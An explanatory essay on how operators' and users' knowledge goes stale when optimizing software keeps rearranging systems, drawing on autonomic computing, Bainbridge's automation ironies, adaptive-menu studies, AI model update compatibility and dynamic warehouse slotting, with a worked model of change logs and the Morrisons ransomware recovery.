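# How human understanding decays when optimizers keep changing a system

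## What it means for understanding of a system to fall out of date

Some software keeps rearranging the system it runs to make it faster or cheaper, so people's knowledge of the arrangement goes out of date. Suppose a booking service slows to a crawl, and the operator's diagram puts the bookings database on server 4 and a spare copy on server 7. She restarts server 4, which changes nothing, and then tries to switch bookings over to server 7, which no longer holds the copy. The diagram was right last month, but since then a program that searches for cheaper ways to use the machines has saved money by moving the database to server 9 and giving server 7 to the accounts department. The operator has lost twenty minutes and interrupted the accounts department's work by relying on the old diagram.

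A program like this is an *optimizer*, which is software that repeatedly changes a system to improve a measured objective, such as travel distance, delay or processing cost. A *reconfiguration* is a change the optimizer makes to how the system is arranged, such as moving the database, rather than part of the system's ordinary work, such as recording a booking. The operator's *mental model* is what she believes about how the system is arranged and how it will behave, and she relies on it to predict and repair the system. *Stale knowledge* is the part of a mental model or document that was true until a reconfiguration made it false. It is often worse than ignorance, because an operator who never knew where the database was would have looked it up.

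People's understanding can fall out of date wherever software rearranges menus, replaces an AI model under its users, moves warehouse stock, drops database indexes, retimes traffic signals, trades at high speed, reconfigures cloud systems or rewrites code. This doesn't always matter. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about system failures, points out in *Making peace with the imperfect nature of mental models* (2023) that mental models are always incomplete and often stale, but usually good enough for operations work. He adds that every incident is a surprise, and that a surprise is a gap between somebody's model and reality. So the harm from stale knowledge tends to come all at once, when somebody has to act on it.

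### The loop

The standard description of how an optimizer works comes from IBM. In 2001 the company warned that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to install, configure and tune. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) proposed systems that manage themselves according to goals set by administrators. They proposed this because a large database could have hundreds of adjustable parameters, few people knew how to set them, and tuning one subsystem could have unexpected effects on the rest.

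Their design is a loop with four phases, all drawing on a shared store of knowledge. Engineers call it MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. In the booking example it would run like this:

1. **Monitor.** The optimizer collects measurements: how busy each server is, how long requests take, what each machine costs.
2. **Analyse.** It compares the measurements with its goals and determines whether a change is called for. Server 4 costs more than the database's workload justifies.
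3. **Plan.** It works out a sequence of actions, here copying the database to server 9 and redirecting requests.
4. **Execute.** It carries out the plan, and the next round of monitoring measures the result.

The shared knowledge in a MAPE-K loop includes a model of the system, which the software updates, but no phase of the loop updates the operator's understanding. In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) criticize the loop for not explicitly addressing how people and machines interact. They work on emergency-response drones, where a static picture of the situation is out of date within seconds. They conclude that people need live views of the system and a history of its actions, so that they can find out why it did what it did.

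Kephart and Chess expected people to lose interest in details such as the movements of data and applications, just as callers ignore the route a phone call takes through the network. They thought this was mostly a good thing. Callers lose nothing by not knowing the route, and an administrator who no longer tunes hundreds of parameters by hand has time for other work. But the comparison works less well for whoever has to repair the network. Kephart and Chess also warned that mistakes in the goals people set would be very hard to trace, since the goals affect the configuration only indirectly. Two years later, *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart 2005) described a related challenge that researchers were only beginning to address. Software has to work out which components depend on which while the configuration keeps changing, so its knowledge can fall out of date too.

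### Bainbridge's argument

The worry that automation erodes abilities it still depends on is much older than these systems. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. The paper begins with designers who think human operators are unreliable and try to eliminate them. These designers automate everything they can, which leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including those the designers found too difficult to automate. In most plants, the operators' remaining work is to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

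Taking over from a machine requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a novice again. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and the situation calls for more skill than usual.

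Diagnosis becomes harder in a similar way. People retrieve knowledge easily when they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Diagnosis also depends on short-term knowledge of the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must act on an alarm at once has no time to do this.

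Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Operators are traditionally made to keep a log, but Bainbridge objected that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Her deepest objection was to having a person monitor a computer's decisions, a task she called impossible. If the computer makes the decisions because it is quicker and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can check them as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and may lack the knowledge to do even that.

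She based her argument on other people's studies and ran no experiment to test it as a whole. The parts about attention and fading skill have the strongest evidence. Based on those parts, she recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or else practice on a simulator. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely get to intervene.

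David Patterson, a computer scientist, later applied the argument to people who run computers. According to his slide *ACME: The Automation Irony*, automation hinders understanding by making the system less visible and more complex, and by depriving operators of the hands-on experience they use to build models for troubleshooting.

### What continuous change adds

In Bainbridge's account, the operator forgets how to run a plant that hasn't changed. The valves are where they were when she trained, so a week of practice restores most of her skill. When an optimizer keeps changing the system, practice still prevents forgetting, but it can't keep her knowledge from going out of date. A simulator built last month teaches last month's arrangement. An operator who has drilled on it will switch over to server 7 faster and more confidently than one who hasn't, even if the optimizer has since changed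 what server 7 does.

Some knowledge, such as how databases copy themselves or what an overloaded server looks like, stays true when everything moves to a different machine. Bainbridge recommended training in general strategies because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and this advice holds up better under continuous change than her advice about practising specific responses. But a repair also requires specific knowledge, since an operator who knows to switch to the spare copy of a database still has to find it.

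Bainbridge came close to the problem of continuous change when she discussed a colleague's suggestion that a computer might detect which kind of skill an operator was using and change the displays to suit. She replied that nobody knew how much display changes outside operators' control would confuse them, and that operators needed time to adjust even to a change of activity they had chosen themselves.

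### Losses and remedies

Reconfiguration can cost the people responsible for a system three different things.

People's understanding of a system is held in their mental models and in documents such as diagrams, manuals and written procedures. Either can fall out of date while the other stays current. An engineer may know that the database has moved but never correct the diagram, in which case the knowledge is lost when she leaves. Or software may redraw the diagram every hour while nobody looks at it, leaving people with outdated mental models.

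Finally, the operator can lose the ability to return the system to an earlier state. In Kephart and Chess's example of how this should work, an upgrade installs five new modules and tests find faulty output from three of them within minutes. The system returns to its old version while another component uses the logs to work out which module caused the fault. Going back is easy here because so little time has passed. After a month, other parts of the system may have adapted to the new arrangement. Kephart noted that when one learning component changes its behaviour, it changes the environment of all the others. Even with an exact record of where the database used to be, the operator may be unable to return it there because something else now occupies server 4.

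There are also three remedies, which do not correspond one-to-one with the losses. *Reversibility* is the ability to restore an earlier state in full, with the necessary authority and records already in place. It lets an operator undo a change she does not understand, but she will understand the system no better afterwards. Where full restoration is impossible, *compensation* may still be possible. This is an action, such as a refund, that offsets an earlier one without restoring the earlier state exactly.

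A *change log* is a record of what was changed, when, by which process and, ideally, why. People can use it to correct both documents and mental models, but someone still has to make the corrections.

A *legibility constraint* requires an optimizer to keep its changes, or their results, in a form people can follow and predict. In an early version, Bainbridge wrote that if an operator must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them using methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even where another method would be technically more efficient. Of the three remedies, this one most directly gives up some of the performance the optimizer was installed to deliver.

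### A model with 1,000 settings

Some arithmetic with invented numbers illustrates how change, checking and logs interact.

Suppose a system has 1,000 settings, and the staff know all of them on the first day. Every day the optimizer changes 20 at random, and no setting ever returns to an old value. Each setting has a 98% chance of staying the same for one day and a 0.98^t chance of staying the same for t days. That chance falls to one half after about 34 days (ln 0.5 / ln 0.98). If the staff never recheck the settings, what they know is still correct for about 16% of them after 90 days, and for fewer than one in a thousand after a year.

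Now suppose the staff recheck 10 settings a day and currently know a share K of all settings correctly. The optimizer makes its 20 daily changes regardless of which settings the staff know, so on average 20K of them make a known setting stale. The rest affect settings the staff already had wrong.

With a change log, the staff can see which settings have changed since they last looked, and they spend all 10 checks on those. They gain 10 settings a day and lose 20K. The share settles where the two are equal:

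20K = 10, so K = 10/20 = 50%.

Without a log they pick settings to recheck at random. Only a fraction 1 − K of the checks hit a stale setting, and the others confirm what the staff already knew. The daily gain is 10(1 − K), and the balance becomes:

20K = 10(1 − K), so K = 10/(10 + 20) = 33%.

If rechecking rises to 20 a day, the equation for staff with a log becomes 20K = 20, so the known share is 100%. Staff who start with full knowledge keep it by reviewing each day's changes that day. If they start with a backlog, it shrinks by 2% a day. For staff who check blindly, without a log, the equation is 20K = 20(1 − K), so the known share is 50%, which staff with a log had already reached with half as much rechecking.

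Research on web search has studied a problem similar to the random case. Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* calculates how much of a stored copy of the web stays up to date when pages change on their own and a program revisits them at a limited rate. If the program picks pages at random, the fresh share is 1/(1 + r), where r is the rate of change divided by the rate of revisiting, which gives the same 33% and 50%. If it visits every page in a fixed order and then starts again, the fresh share is (1 − e^(−r))/r, which is 43% at 10 checks a day and 63% at 20. Staff without a log can therefore keep more of their knowledge up to date just by checking settings in a fixed order, since they no longer recheck some settings twice in a week while neglecting others for a year.

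| Settings rechecked each day | Known share with a change log | Without a log, fixed rota | Without a log, random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 43% | 33% |
| 20 | 100% | 63% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 79% | 67% |

The top row matters as much as the others because staff could realistically have almost no time to check. A log then barely raises the share of settings they know, since nearly any setting they pick will be stale. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the researchers' own AI company, found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. In engineering and research, reading one week's output would have taken 424 hours, as Hochstein points out in *Anthropic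 and the changing nature of work*, and a week has only 168. Most of that text is not a record of changes, and a good log would be far shorter. Still, the study found that human attention limits what the agents can deliver, which suggests that checks per day are the scarce quantity in such workplaces.

Staff with a log are right about half the settings, compared with a third for staff who check at random. Unlike the others, they also know which settings to distrust, so during an incident they can look up the few that matter. The known share doesn't measure this second benefit.

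The level at which K settles depends only on the ratio of changes to checks. Cutting the optimizer from 20 changes a day to 10 therefore improves understanding as much as doubling the staff's checking. A cap on changes is one of the simplest legibility constraints. Reversibility is not in the equations and does not change K, but it reduces the harm a wrong belief causes.

The assumption that changes fall at random matters a lot here. If the optimizer kept changing the same 100 settings, the staff would stay right about the other 900 without checking anything, and the share they know would never drop below 90%. That is less reassuring if the 100 are the ones an operator needs at night.

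## Experiments on menus and AI models that change under their users

Most of the controlled evidence on the downsides of rearrangement for users comes from software menus. A menu that reorders itself by use is a very small optimizer. It makes the commands a person chooses most quicker to reach, but each reordering makes part of what that person remembers about the menu wrong.

In *Dynamic versus static menus*, Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989) had 63 people complete 24 tasks with a menu-driven program. For 12 tasks the items kept a fixed order, and for the other 12 the most frequently chosen items moved to the top. People with the changing menus were significantly slower in the first set of tasks, but after everyone switched for the second set, the type of menu made no difference to speed. 81% of people preferred the fixed menus. Changing menus may mainly slow people who are still learning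 where things are, although the switch halfway through makes this hard to separate from the effect of ordinary practice.

A later experiment gave the changing menu a tougher opponent. Findlater and McGrenere, in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), used "split" menus, which have a short section at the top for four favoured items. They compared three ways of filling it:

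- In the fixed menu, the researchers put in the four items each participant was going to need most, which they knew because they had written the task.
- The self-adjusting menu started with the same four, but could swap one out after any selection. It kept two items for frequent use and two for recent use.
- The customizable menu started with an empty top section, and participants filled it themselves.

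Each of 27 students used all three menus, making the same 200 selections twice on each. The selections came from 20 weeks of an office assistant's use of Microsoft Word. The researchers replaced the command names with cities, drinks and the like, so that knowing Word would not help. On the second run, the 200 selections took an average of 306.5 seconds with the fixed menu, 318.8 with the customizable one and 331.6 with the self-adjusting one. The self-adjusting menu was 8% slower than the fixed one, a difference of about an eighth of a second per selection.

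Five students customized badly or not at all, which raised the average time for the customizable menu. The other 22 averaged 300.7 seconds with it, almost the same as their time with the fixed menu. Of the 27 students, fifteen liked the customizable menu best, eight preferred the self-adjusting one, and only four preferred the fixed one, although the fixed menu was the fastest on average. Fifteen students found the self-adjusting menu the most frustrating.

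Nobody could have this experiment's fixed menu in practice, because it depended on knowing the future. The first run allows a fairer comparison, because the customizable menu then had nothing in its top section and worked like an ordinary menu. The students needed 410.7 seconds with it and 354.2 with the self-adjusting menu. Findlater and McGrenere reported no significance test for that difference, but it suggests that a self-adjusting menu can be faster than the ordinary menu it replaces and still slower than an equally good arrangement that does not change. One student called the self-adjusting menus fast "before you know where things are really".

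Customizing also takes time, an average of 142 seconds for the students. The customized menu then saved them 13 seconds per 200 selections compared with the self-adjusting one. At that rate, it takes 11 runs of 200 selections to make up the time spent customizing, and the office assistant took about a month to make 200 selections.

### When rearranging helps

Ten years earlier, Sears and Shneiderman's *Split Menus* (1994) had reported that split menus cut selection times by 17 to 58% in two workplace studies and were significantly faster than alphabetical menus in a controlled experiment. *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, by Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006), suggested that the pace of change explains why these results conflict with Findlater and McGrenere's. Sears and Shneiderman's layout changed at most once per session, while Findlater and McGrenere's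 could change after every selection. This would fit the arithmetic of the previous section, where understanding depended on the ratio of changes to checks. But Sears and Shneiderman compared split menus with ordinary ones, while Findlater and McGrenere compared a changing split menu with an ideal fixed one, so both results could hold even if pace mattered little.

Greenberg and Witten had an even earlier success in 1985 with a telephone directory that kept restructuring its menus to shorten the path to frequently used names. People found names faster than with a fixed version. Gajos and colleagues found this surprising because each adaptation changed the structure drastically. They explain it by the directory's size. It had over a thousand entries, too many for users to firmly remember where each one was. If so, users had little knowledge for the restructuring to make outdated.

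Their own experiments used three variants of Microsoft Word's toolbars to test whether software can offer a shortcut without disturbing what people already know. The first copied promising commands to an extra toolbar and left the originals in place. The second moved commands from pop-up menus to the main toolbar, which pushed the neighbouring buttons aside. The third coloured promising commands magenta.

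Twenty-six volunteers edited flowcharts, tables and posters with each variant and with plain Word. They rated the copying design significantly higher than plain Word, but did not rate the moving design significantly higher than plain Word. Their times varied too much to reveal a difference, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which eight people pressed whichever button the screen showed. They were significantly faster with the copying design than with no adaptation (p = 0.003), and the moving design's advantage over no adaptation was close to significant (p = 0.073).

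In this work, the eight participants' times with the copying and moving designs did not differ significantly. *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009), a review of the field, therefore overstates the result when it credits the work with showing that copying is faster. The better argument for copying is that what users already know stays true. They can ignore the extra toolbar and use Word exactly as before, but if a button moves and they don't notice, they will reach for it in the old place and miss.

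Menus can also adapt without moving items, by changing when the items appear. In *Ephemeral Adaptation* (2009), Findlater, Moffatt and colleagues designed a menu that shows three predicted items immediately and fades in the others, in their usual places, over half a second. They tested it on 48 people in two experiments. When the predictions included the wanted item 79% of the time, people were faster than with an ordinary menu. When the predictions included it 50% of the time, people were not significantly slower.

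These designs all limit the harm a wrong guess can do. The main experiment on whether people need to understand how the software makes its guesses went against the researchers' expectations. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) gave 23 people an extra toolbar with eight changing buttons. In the predictable version, the toolbar showed the eight buttons they had used most recently, a rule most of them worked out. In the other version, the buttons changed at random. The researchers also fixed how often the toolbar contained the button a participant needed next. The table shows the average time for a set of tasks.

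| | Needed button present 50% of the time | Needed button present 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable toolbar | 199 seconds | 177 seconds |
| Random toolbar | 196 seconds | 176 seconds |

Higher accuracy saved about 20 seconds, and predictability had no significant effect on speed. Predictability did affect people's sense of control, which they rated at 4.73 on a seven-point scale with the predictable toolbar and 3.73 with the random one.

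This result is evidence against assuming that a legibility constraint will improve performance enough to offset its drawbacks. However, the original buttons never moved, so anyone who misjudged the toolbar lost only the time it took to glance at it. Eye-tracking of a smaller group suggested that people looked in vain 41% of the time with the random toolbar and 34% of the time with the predictable one. Unpredictability would probably have hurt performance more if the random changes had affected the only copy of each button, but the experiment did not test that.

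### Features people never learn about

Software that hides or demotes what a person doesn't use can also keep that person from ever learning about it. In *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*, Findlater and McGrenere (2007) looked for this effect in 30 people new to PowerPoint. Ten began with the full set of 260 commands, ten with a reduced set of 44, and ten with a version that marked the advanced commands with a small cross and disabled them. After a simple task, everyone moved to the full version for a longer task.

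The group with the reduced set found commands faster in the simple task than the group with the full set, and was no slower at finding the same commands later. The researchers then tested people's memory of 20 real commands that neither task had required, mixed with five invented ones. To correct for guessing, they subtracted the percentage of invented commands a person claimed to remember from the percentage of real ones. On this measure, people who had started with the full set recognized 7.1 of the 20 commands, compared with 3.1 for those who had started with the reduced set.

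The gap looks less solid in the raw scores. The full-version group recognized 46% of the real commands and the reduced-version group 36%, a difference of ten points. The correction doubled that to 20 points because the reduced-version group claimed to remember 24% of the invented commands and the full-version group only 10%. Each person saw only five invented commands, so the reduced-version group averaged less than one extra false memory per person. The groups did not differ in how long they took to find 18 advanced commands they had not used before. Also, the researchers, not a self-adjusting program, chose which commands to hide.

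Studies of adaptive menus support the same concern more directly. Findlater and Gajos report that when such menus accurately predicted what people needed, people worked efficiently but noticed fewer of the features they weren't using. Less accurate menus were slower to use but left people more aware of those features. A follow-up found that highly accurate adaptation also made people perform worse on new tasks. In her doctoral thesis, *Supporting feature awareness and improving performance with personalized graphical user interfaces* (2009), Findlater concluded from three studies that personalization can make people recognize fewer unused features and perform worse on tasks that need them.

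So the loss can grow as the optimizer improves. When a menu is nearly always right, people have little reason to look further, and Bainbridge argued about plant operators that people build usable knowledge by using it. This hardly matters for someone who needs the same six commands every day, but it matters more in complicated software whose users are supposed to become experts.

### A better model and a worse team

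Someone who works with an AI model has to learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge out of date even if the interface stays the same. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this with people who received advice from a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories. The classifier made mistakes under particular conditions, which the researchers call its error boundary. For example, a hypothetical classifier might fail on objects that are both red and square. Participants learned the boundary by experience, and then the researchers updated the classifier.

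All the updates made the classifier more accurate. One group's new classifier kept the old error boundary, a second group's had a different but compatible boundary, and a third group's was incompatible, making mistakes where the old classifier had been reliable. Compatible updates improved the performance of the person and classifier as a team. With the incompatible update, the team did worse than if it had kept the old, less accurate classifier, because people had to learn the new boundary. Performance fell after the update and then stabilized again.

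To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues defined a *compatibility score*. It is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new mistakes. Each new mistake is a *regression*, a case where a change meant to improve performance makes part of the system slower or worse.

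A better model can make a team perform worse, as a hypothetical example shows. An AI model labels each invoice genuine or fraudulent, and a clerk makes the final decision. Of ten invoices, seven are domestic and three are foreign. The old model labels all the domestic ones correctly and all the foreign ones incorrectly. The clerk has learned this, so she accepts its labels for domestic invoices and checks the foreign ones herself, always correctly. The team therefore gets all ten right, although the model alone gets only seven.

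Now the supplier offers two updates. Update A gets all three foreign invoices right but one domestic invoice wrong. Update B gets all the domestic invoices right but only one of the foreign ones. The clerk doesn't know what has changed and carries on as before.

| | Model alone | Compatibility with old model | Clerk and model together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 7 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 |
| Update A | 9 of 10 | 6/7 = 86% | 9 of 10 |
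| Update B | 8 of 10 | 7/7 = 100% | 10 of 10 |

Update A is the most accurate model, but the team performs worst with it. The clerk's outdated knowledge causes two problems. She still distrusts the model on foreign invoices, which wastes her time but causes no errors. She also still trusts it on domestic invoices, so she misses a mistake. The compatibility score measures only the second problem.

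Relearning where the model fails may not spare her extra checking. If the mislabelled domestic invoice belongs to a type she can recognize, such as those from one supplier, she can learn to check that type. If it doesn't, she has to check all seven domestic invoices to be sure of catching it, whereas with the old model she had to check only three foreign ones. A model that makes fewer mistakes can therefore need more supervision if its mistakes are harder to describe.

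Bansal and colleagues also proposed a way to train for compatibility. Ordinary training adjusts a model to minimize a loss, L, which measures its errors. They add a penalty:

total loss = L + λD

Here D, which they call *dissonance*, measures the new model's errors only on cases the old model got right, and λ (lambda) sets how much extra those errors count. Suppose each mistake on an invoice counts as 1. Update A makes one mistake that the old model didn't make, so its total loss is 1 + λ. Update B makes two mistakes that the old model also made, so its total loss is 2. Training favours A when λ is less than 1 and B when λ is greater than 1.

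*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) explains that raising λ will probably increase compatibility but lower accuracy, since it pushes the new model towards the old one's predictions. Bansal and colleagues simulated updates in three high-stakes fields and found that developers could use the penalty to explore this trade-off. The penalty is a legibility constraint, because it gives up some possible improvement so that what users have learned about the model stays true. How much improvement is worth giving up depends on how long users take to relearn and how much harm their mistakes do in the meantime. If the clerk would spot update A's weakness within a day, the penalty isn't worth a permanent loss of accuracy.

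### Chatbots

Companies now update language models used by far more people than ever used an experimental classifier. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which is about people who use chatbots for mental health support, points out that users typically have no meaningful say in updates, no record of what changed and no way to decline a change.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) concluded that a new model may start people exploring again. It compared the variety of expressions in the chat logs of 246 people before and after they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on a public website. But these people had chosen GPT-4 themselves and knew it was new, whereas someone whose chatbot changes without notice gets no such prompt to experiment.

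Even direct experience corrects expectations only partly. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) tested six models from the GPT and Claude families, describing the same model to some participants as state-of-the-art and to others as entry-level. After three tasks, both groups' impressions had moved towards reality, but a gap remained. The change in people's impressions was predicted by whether the model had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident about the task themselves, but not by how well they did on the tasks. The study changed how a model was described rather than the model itself, so it is only indirect evidence about updates, but it suggests that people may be slow to notice a drop in quality if the model still seems to be doing what they expected.

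When users do notice a change, they may put more effort into the same approach. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) examined how people search for information by chat. After a disappointing answer, participants wrote longer prompts with more varied words. The paper suggests that they were elaborating their requests instead of changing their approach, and links this to functional fixedness, the tendency to keep using a tool in a familiar way.

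These studies examine what users believe and do, not how often a new language model fails at something its predecessor could handle. Applying the compatibility score to chatbots would also require someone to decide which answers count as right, which is easy for a sum but much harder for advice or a poem.

### Users and maintainers

The menu experiments lasted an hour or two and often tested people new to the interface. Gajos and colleagues noted in 2006 that most studies of adaptation left no time for expertise or muscle memory to develop. This could bias the results in either direction. Long-term users might get used to the changes (there is a hint of this in the second half of Mitchell and Shneiderman's experiment), or they might suffer more because they have more knowledge to lose.

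The systems were also small enough for people to correct their knowledge almost immediately. The 2004 menu experiment used only three menus, each with fewer than 20 items. A participant who looked in the wrong place could see at once that the item was missing and find its new position a moment later. Bansal and colleagues' participants kept working with the updated classifier, so they had repeated chances to learn its new mistakes.

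People who maintain a system get much less of this practice. The operator of the booking service might have no reason to think about the spare database for months, and the first sign that it has moved may be a failed repair. She also has to diagnose faults and put things back, which none of the participants had to do. Their delays of a fraction of a second are therefore a poor guide to how long a stale diagram will prolong an outage. The experiments also didn't test whether a change log or an undo button would have helped.

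## Warehouses where software decides where every item is kept

Warehouse pickers, who collect products for customers' orders, face a much larger version of the menu problem. A picker who walks to the wrong shelf learns only that the product isn't there, and may have tens of thousands of other places to look.

*Slotting* means choosing where to store each product. It matters to companies because walking is expensive. In warehouses where people fetch the goods, picking accounts for 50–75% of operating costs, according to *The Storage Location Assignment and Picker Routing Problem* (2024).

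The oldest policy gives each product a fixed place. Pickers learn where things are, which Batt and Gallino (2018) describe as the policy's main advantage in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*. But this wastes space. Each place has to be big enough for the most stock of that product the company will ever hold, and it stays reserved when the product is out of stock, as *A simulated annealing approach to optimal storing in a multi-level warehouse* (2017) points out.

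A second policy sorts products into classes by demand and gives each class a zone, with the best sellers closest to the packing tables. A product can go anywhere within its zone. A stricter version ranks every product by how fast it sells. *Optimal Shelf Arrangement to Minimize Robot Retrieval Time* (2022) summarizes research that found this ranking minimizes the expected one-way trip.

Under the third policy, random stowing, workers put incoming goods in any free place and a computer records where. Many online retailers also mix products within a bin, which is known as chaotic storage. A bin at the shoe retailer Zappos might hold 15 to 20 different pairs. This suits clothes shops, whose customers commonly return 20–30% of what they buy, because workers can put a returned dress in any available gap. Random stowing saves space, but Batt and Gallino note that it does not inherently require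 more or less walking than fixed placement.

### When moving stock pays

In *dynamic slotting*, software keeps revising these choices and moves stock as demand shifts. Sun cream might get a place near the packing tables in May and lose it in September. In simple form, the software tries to minimize

total time = T × (f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ + …) + M

For each product, f is the number of times a day pickers are expected to fetch it, and t is the travel time per fetch. T is the number of days the new layout will stay useful, and M is the time spent moving stock. A move is worthwhile if it saves more than M in travel time over those T days.

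In Batt and Gallino's data from a women's clothing warehouse in California, each extra foot of travel added 0.21 seconds to a pick, so moving a product to an empty place 50 feet closer would save roughly 10.5 seconds per pick. If the move takes 20 minutes (an invented figure), it takes about 114 picks to make up that time. That is under three days for a product ordered 40 times a day, but nearly four months for one ordered once a day, and by then demand may have shifted again.

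There is therefore no single best interval for re-slotting a whole warehouse. According to *The Storage Location Assignment and Picker Routing Problem*, completely reworking the storage plan from day to day may seem unrealistic, but warehouses choose places for replenished items several times a day. Those items have to be put somewhere anyway, so putting them in a better place takes almost no extra work. A warehouse can change most of its layout this way in a few weeks without anyone ordering a rearrangement.

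Robots also make items easier to move. In some warehouses they carry whole racks to pickers, who stay at fixed stations. Robots make shorter trips if they leave each rack in the next free place, but racks that nobody needs any more can then end up in the best spots. *Active repositioning of storage units in Robotic Mobile Fulfillment Systems* (2018) describes two solutions. The system can choose a place for each rack based on its contents, or it can send robots to move badly placed racks.

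*Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026) is a method for optimizing shelf layouts in automated warehouses. It scores each empty place a shelf could move to by the expected congestion there plus the distance to the workstations, weighted by demand for what the shelf holds. The score doesn't include the work of moving the shelf or what people know about the current layout. Amazon's *DeepFleet* (2025) is a set of models trained to predict how fleets of warehouse robots will move. Amazon intends it to be used for forecasting congestion, adapting routes and rescheduling work, so it would change how robots travel more than where the stock is.

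The gains from better placement vary a lot. *Impact of storage assignment decisions on a bucket brigade order picking line* analyses a method in which workers keep a fixed order along a rack and share out the work as they go. Changing where products are stored could raise productivity by 20% in some conditions, such as when workers differ widely in skill, but made very little difference in others. Productivity can also rise without moving any stock. In Batt and Gallino's simulations, it rose by about 5% when picks were assigned and routed to take account of distance, how tightly packed the bins were and how experienced each picker was.

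### What pickers still learn

When items have fixed places, staff memorize them and so hold a second copy of the computer's location table. Dynamic slotting makes parts of that copy outdated, and random stowing prevents it from forming, which leaves the computer's table as the only record. Robots could later return every rack to its old position, but this would not restore what the pickers had forgotten.

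Pickers in a chaotic warehouse still get faster with experience. Batt and Gallino examined 2.4 million picks over about nine months. A laptop on each picker's cart showed a photograph of the next garment and its bin number, and the picker then searched through the garments hanging there, 47 on average. Pick time fell by 4.2% with each doubling of experience. At that rate, someone who has made 12,800 picks takes about 26% less time per pick than someone who has made 100.

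Pickers got faster only at searching within bins. As they went from novice to experienced, the extra time they needed for a tightly packed bin fell by 86%, while the time they took per foot of travel did not change. Skill at searching a rack of clothes stays useful however often the clothes move, like the general knowledge of databases in the booking example. But pickers would still need the laptop to find the right bin. The study had no comparison group working with fixed places, so it can't show how much time pickers would have saved by remembering where items were.

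Grosse and Glock (2015) observe in *The effect of worker learning on manual order picking processes* that pickers become more familiar with the job over time, but that research on planning their work has largely neglected this learning. A planning model that gives no value to pickers' familiarity with places also leaves out the harm of losing it.

### Finding one item without the table

Suppose the location table is lost and a customer urgently needs one item, which is in one of 50,000 randomly filled bins. Checking a bin takes 10 seconds. On average, the searcher has to check half the bins:

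25,000 × 10 seconds = 250,000 seconds, or about 69 hours.

If she knows that the item is in a particular zone of 500 bins, she checks 250 on average, which takes about 42 minutes.

Ten seconds is optimistic for crowded bins. The average pick in the clothing warehouse took 49 seconds, and travel accounts for roughly 18 of them. That leaves about 31 seconds to find, remove and scan a garment in a bin known to contain it. But a shop usually has several of each product, which shortens the search. If nine identical items are scattered at random, the searcher finds the first, on average, after searching about a tenth of the bins, which takes 14 hours.

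A zone helps only if people can tell which products belong in it. The clothing warehouse gave each size group its own 1,000 bins and stored garments at random within them. A blouse's size doesn't change, so staff can always rule out the bins for other sizes. Zones based on demand are less dependable, because a product leaves its zone when its sales fall. Requiring the software to keep each product within a stable zone is a legibility constraint, and it adds some walking.

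However, searching for items one at a time soon becomes pointless. Looking in all 50,000 bins takes 139 hours, only twice as long as the average search for one item, and staff who write down what they see will have rebuilt the entire table. Even at a minute per bin, 100 people could finish the count in a little over eight hours, as long as they stopped others from moving stock or recorded every move.

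### When the software goes down

Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, had to make such a count in November 2024, after criminals attacked Blue Yonder, a supplier of warehouse software, with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until a ransom is paid. Morrisons lost the systems that managed its fresh food and produce, but those for frozen goods and goods stored at room temperature kept working, according to Logistics Matters' *Blue Yonder responds to ransomware attack* (2024).

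Ross Eggleton, the chain's logistics director, described the recovery in a post quoted in Logistics Matters' *Morrisons group director for logistics on the firm's ransomware comeback* (2024). A million cases were on the warehouse floors, and another half a million were on suppliers' vehicles waiting to come in. On the first day staff made picking sheets by hand, as they had in the 1990s. On the second they divided the available stock among the shops, and on the third they counted everything in the depots. Meanwhile, engineers built a replacement system on new servers. The first of seven sites began using it on day four, and the rest followed, one a night, by day ten. The company also recounted the stock in all 500 shops.

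Manual work therefore kept food moving for three to ten days, depending on the site. It probably helped that fresh food leaves a warehouse quickly, so stock that staff have just put away soon replaces stock they can't locate. Eggleton was describing his own team's success, but Tech Monitor reported that Morrisons could not track its stock for several days, that availability in shops fell significantly and that Christmas sales suffered.

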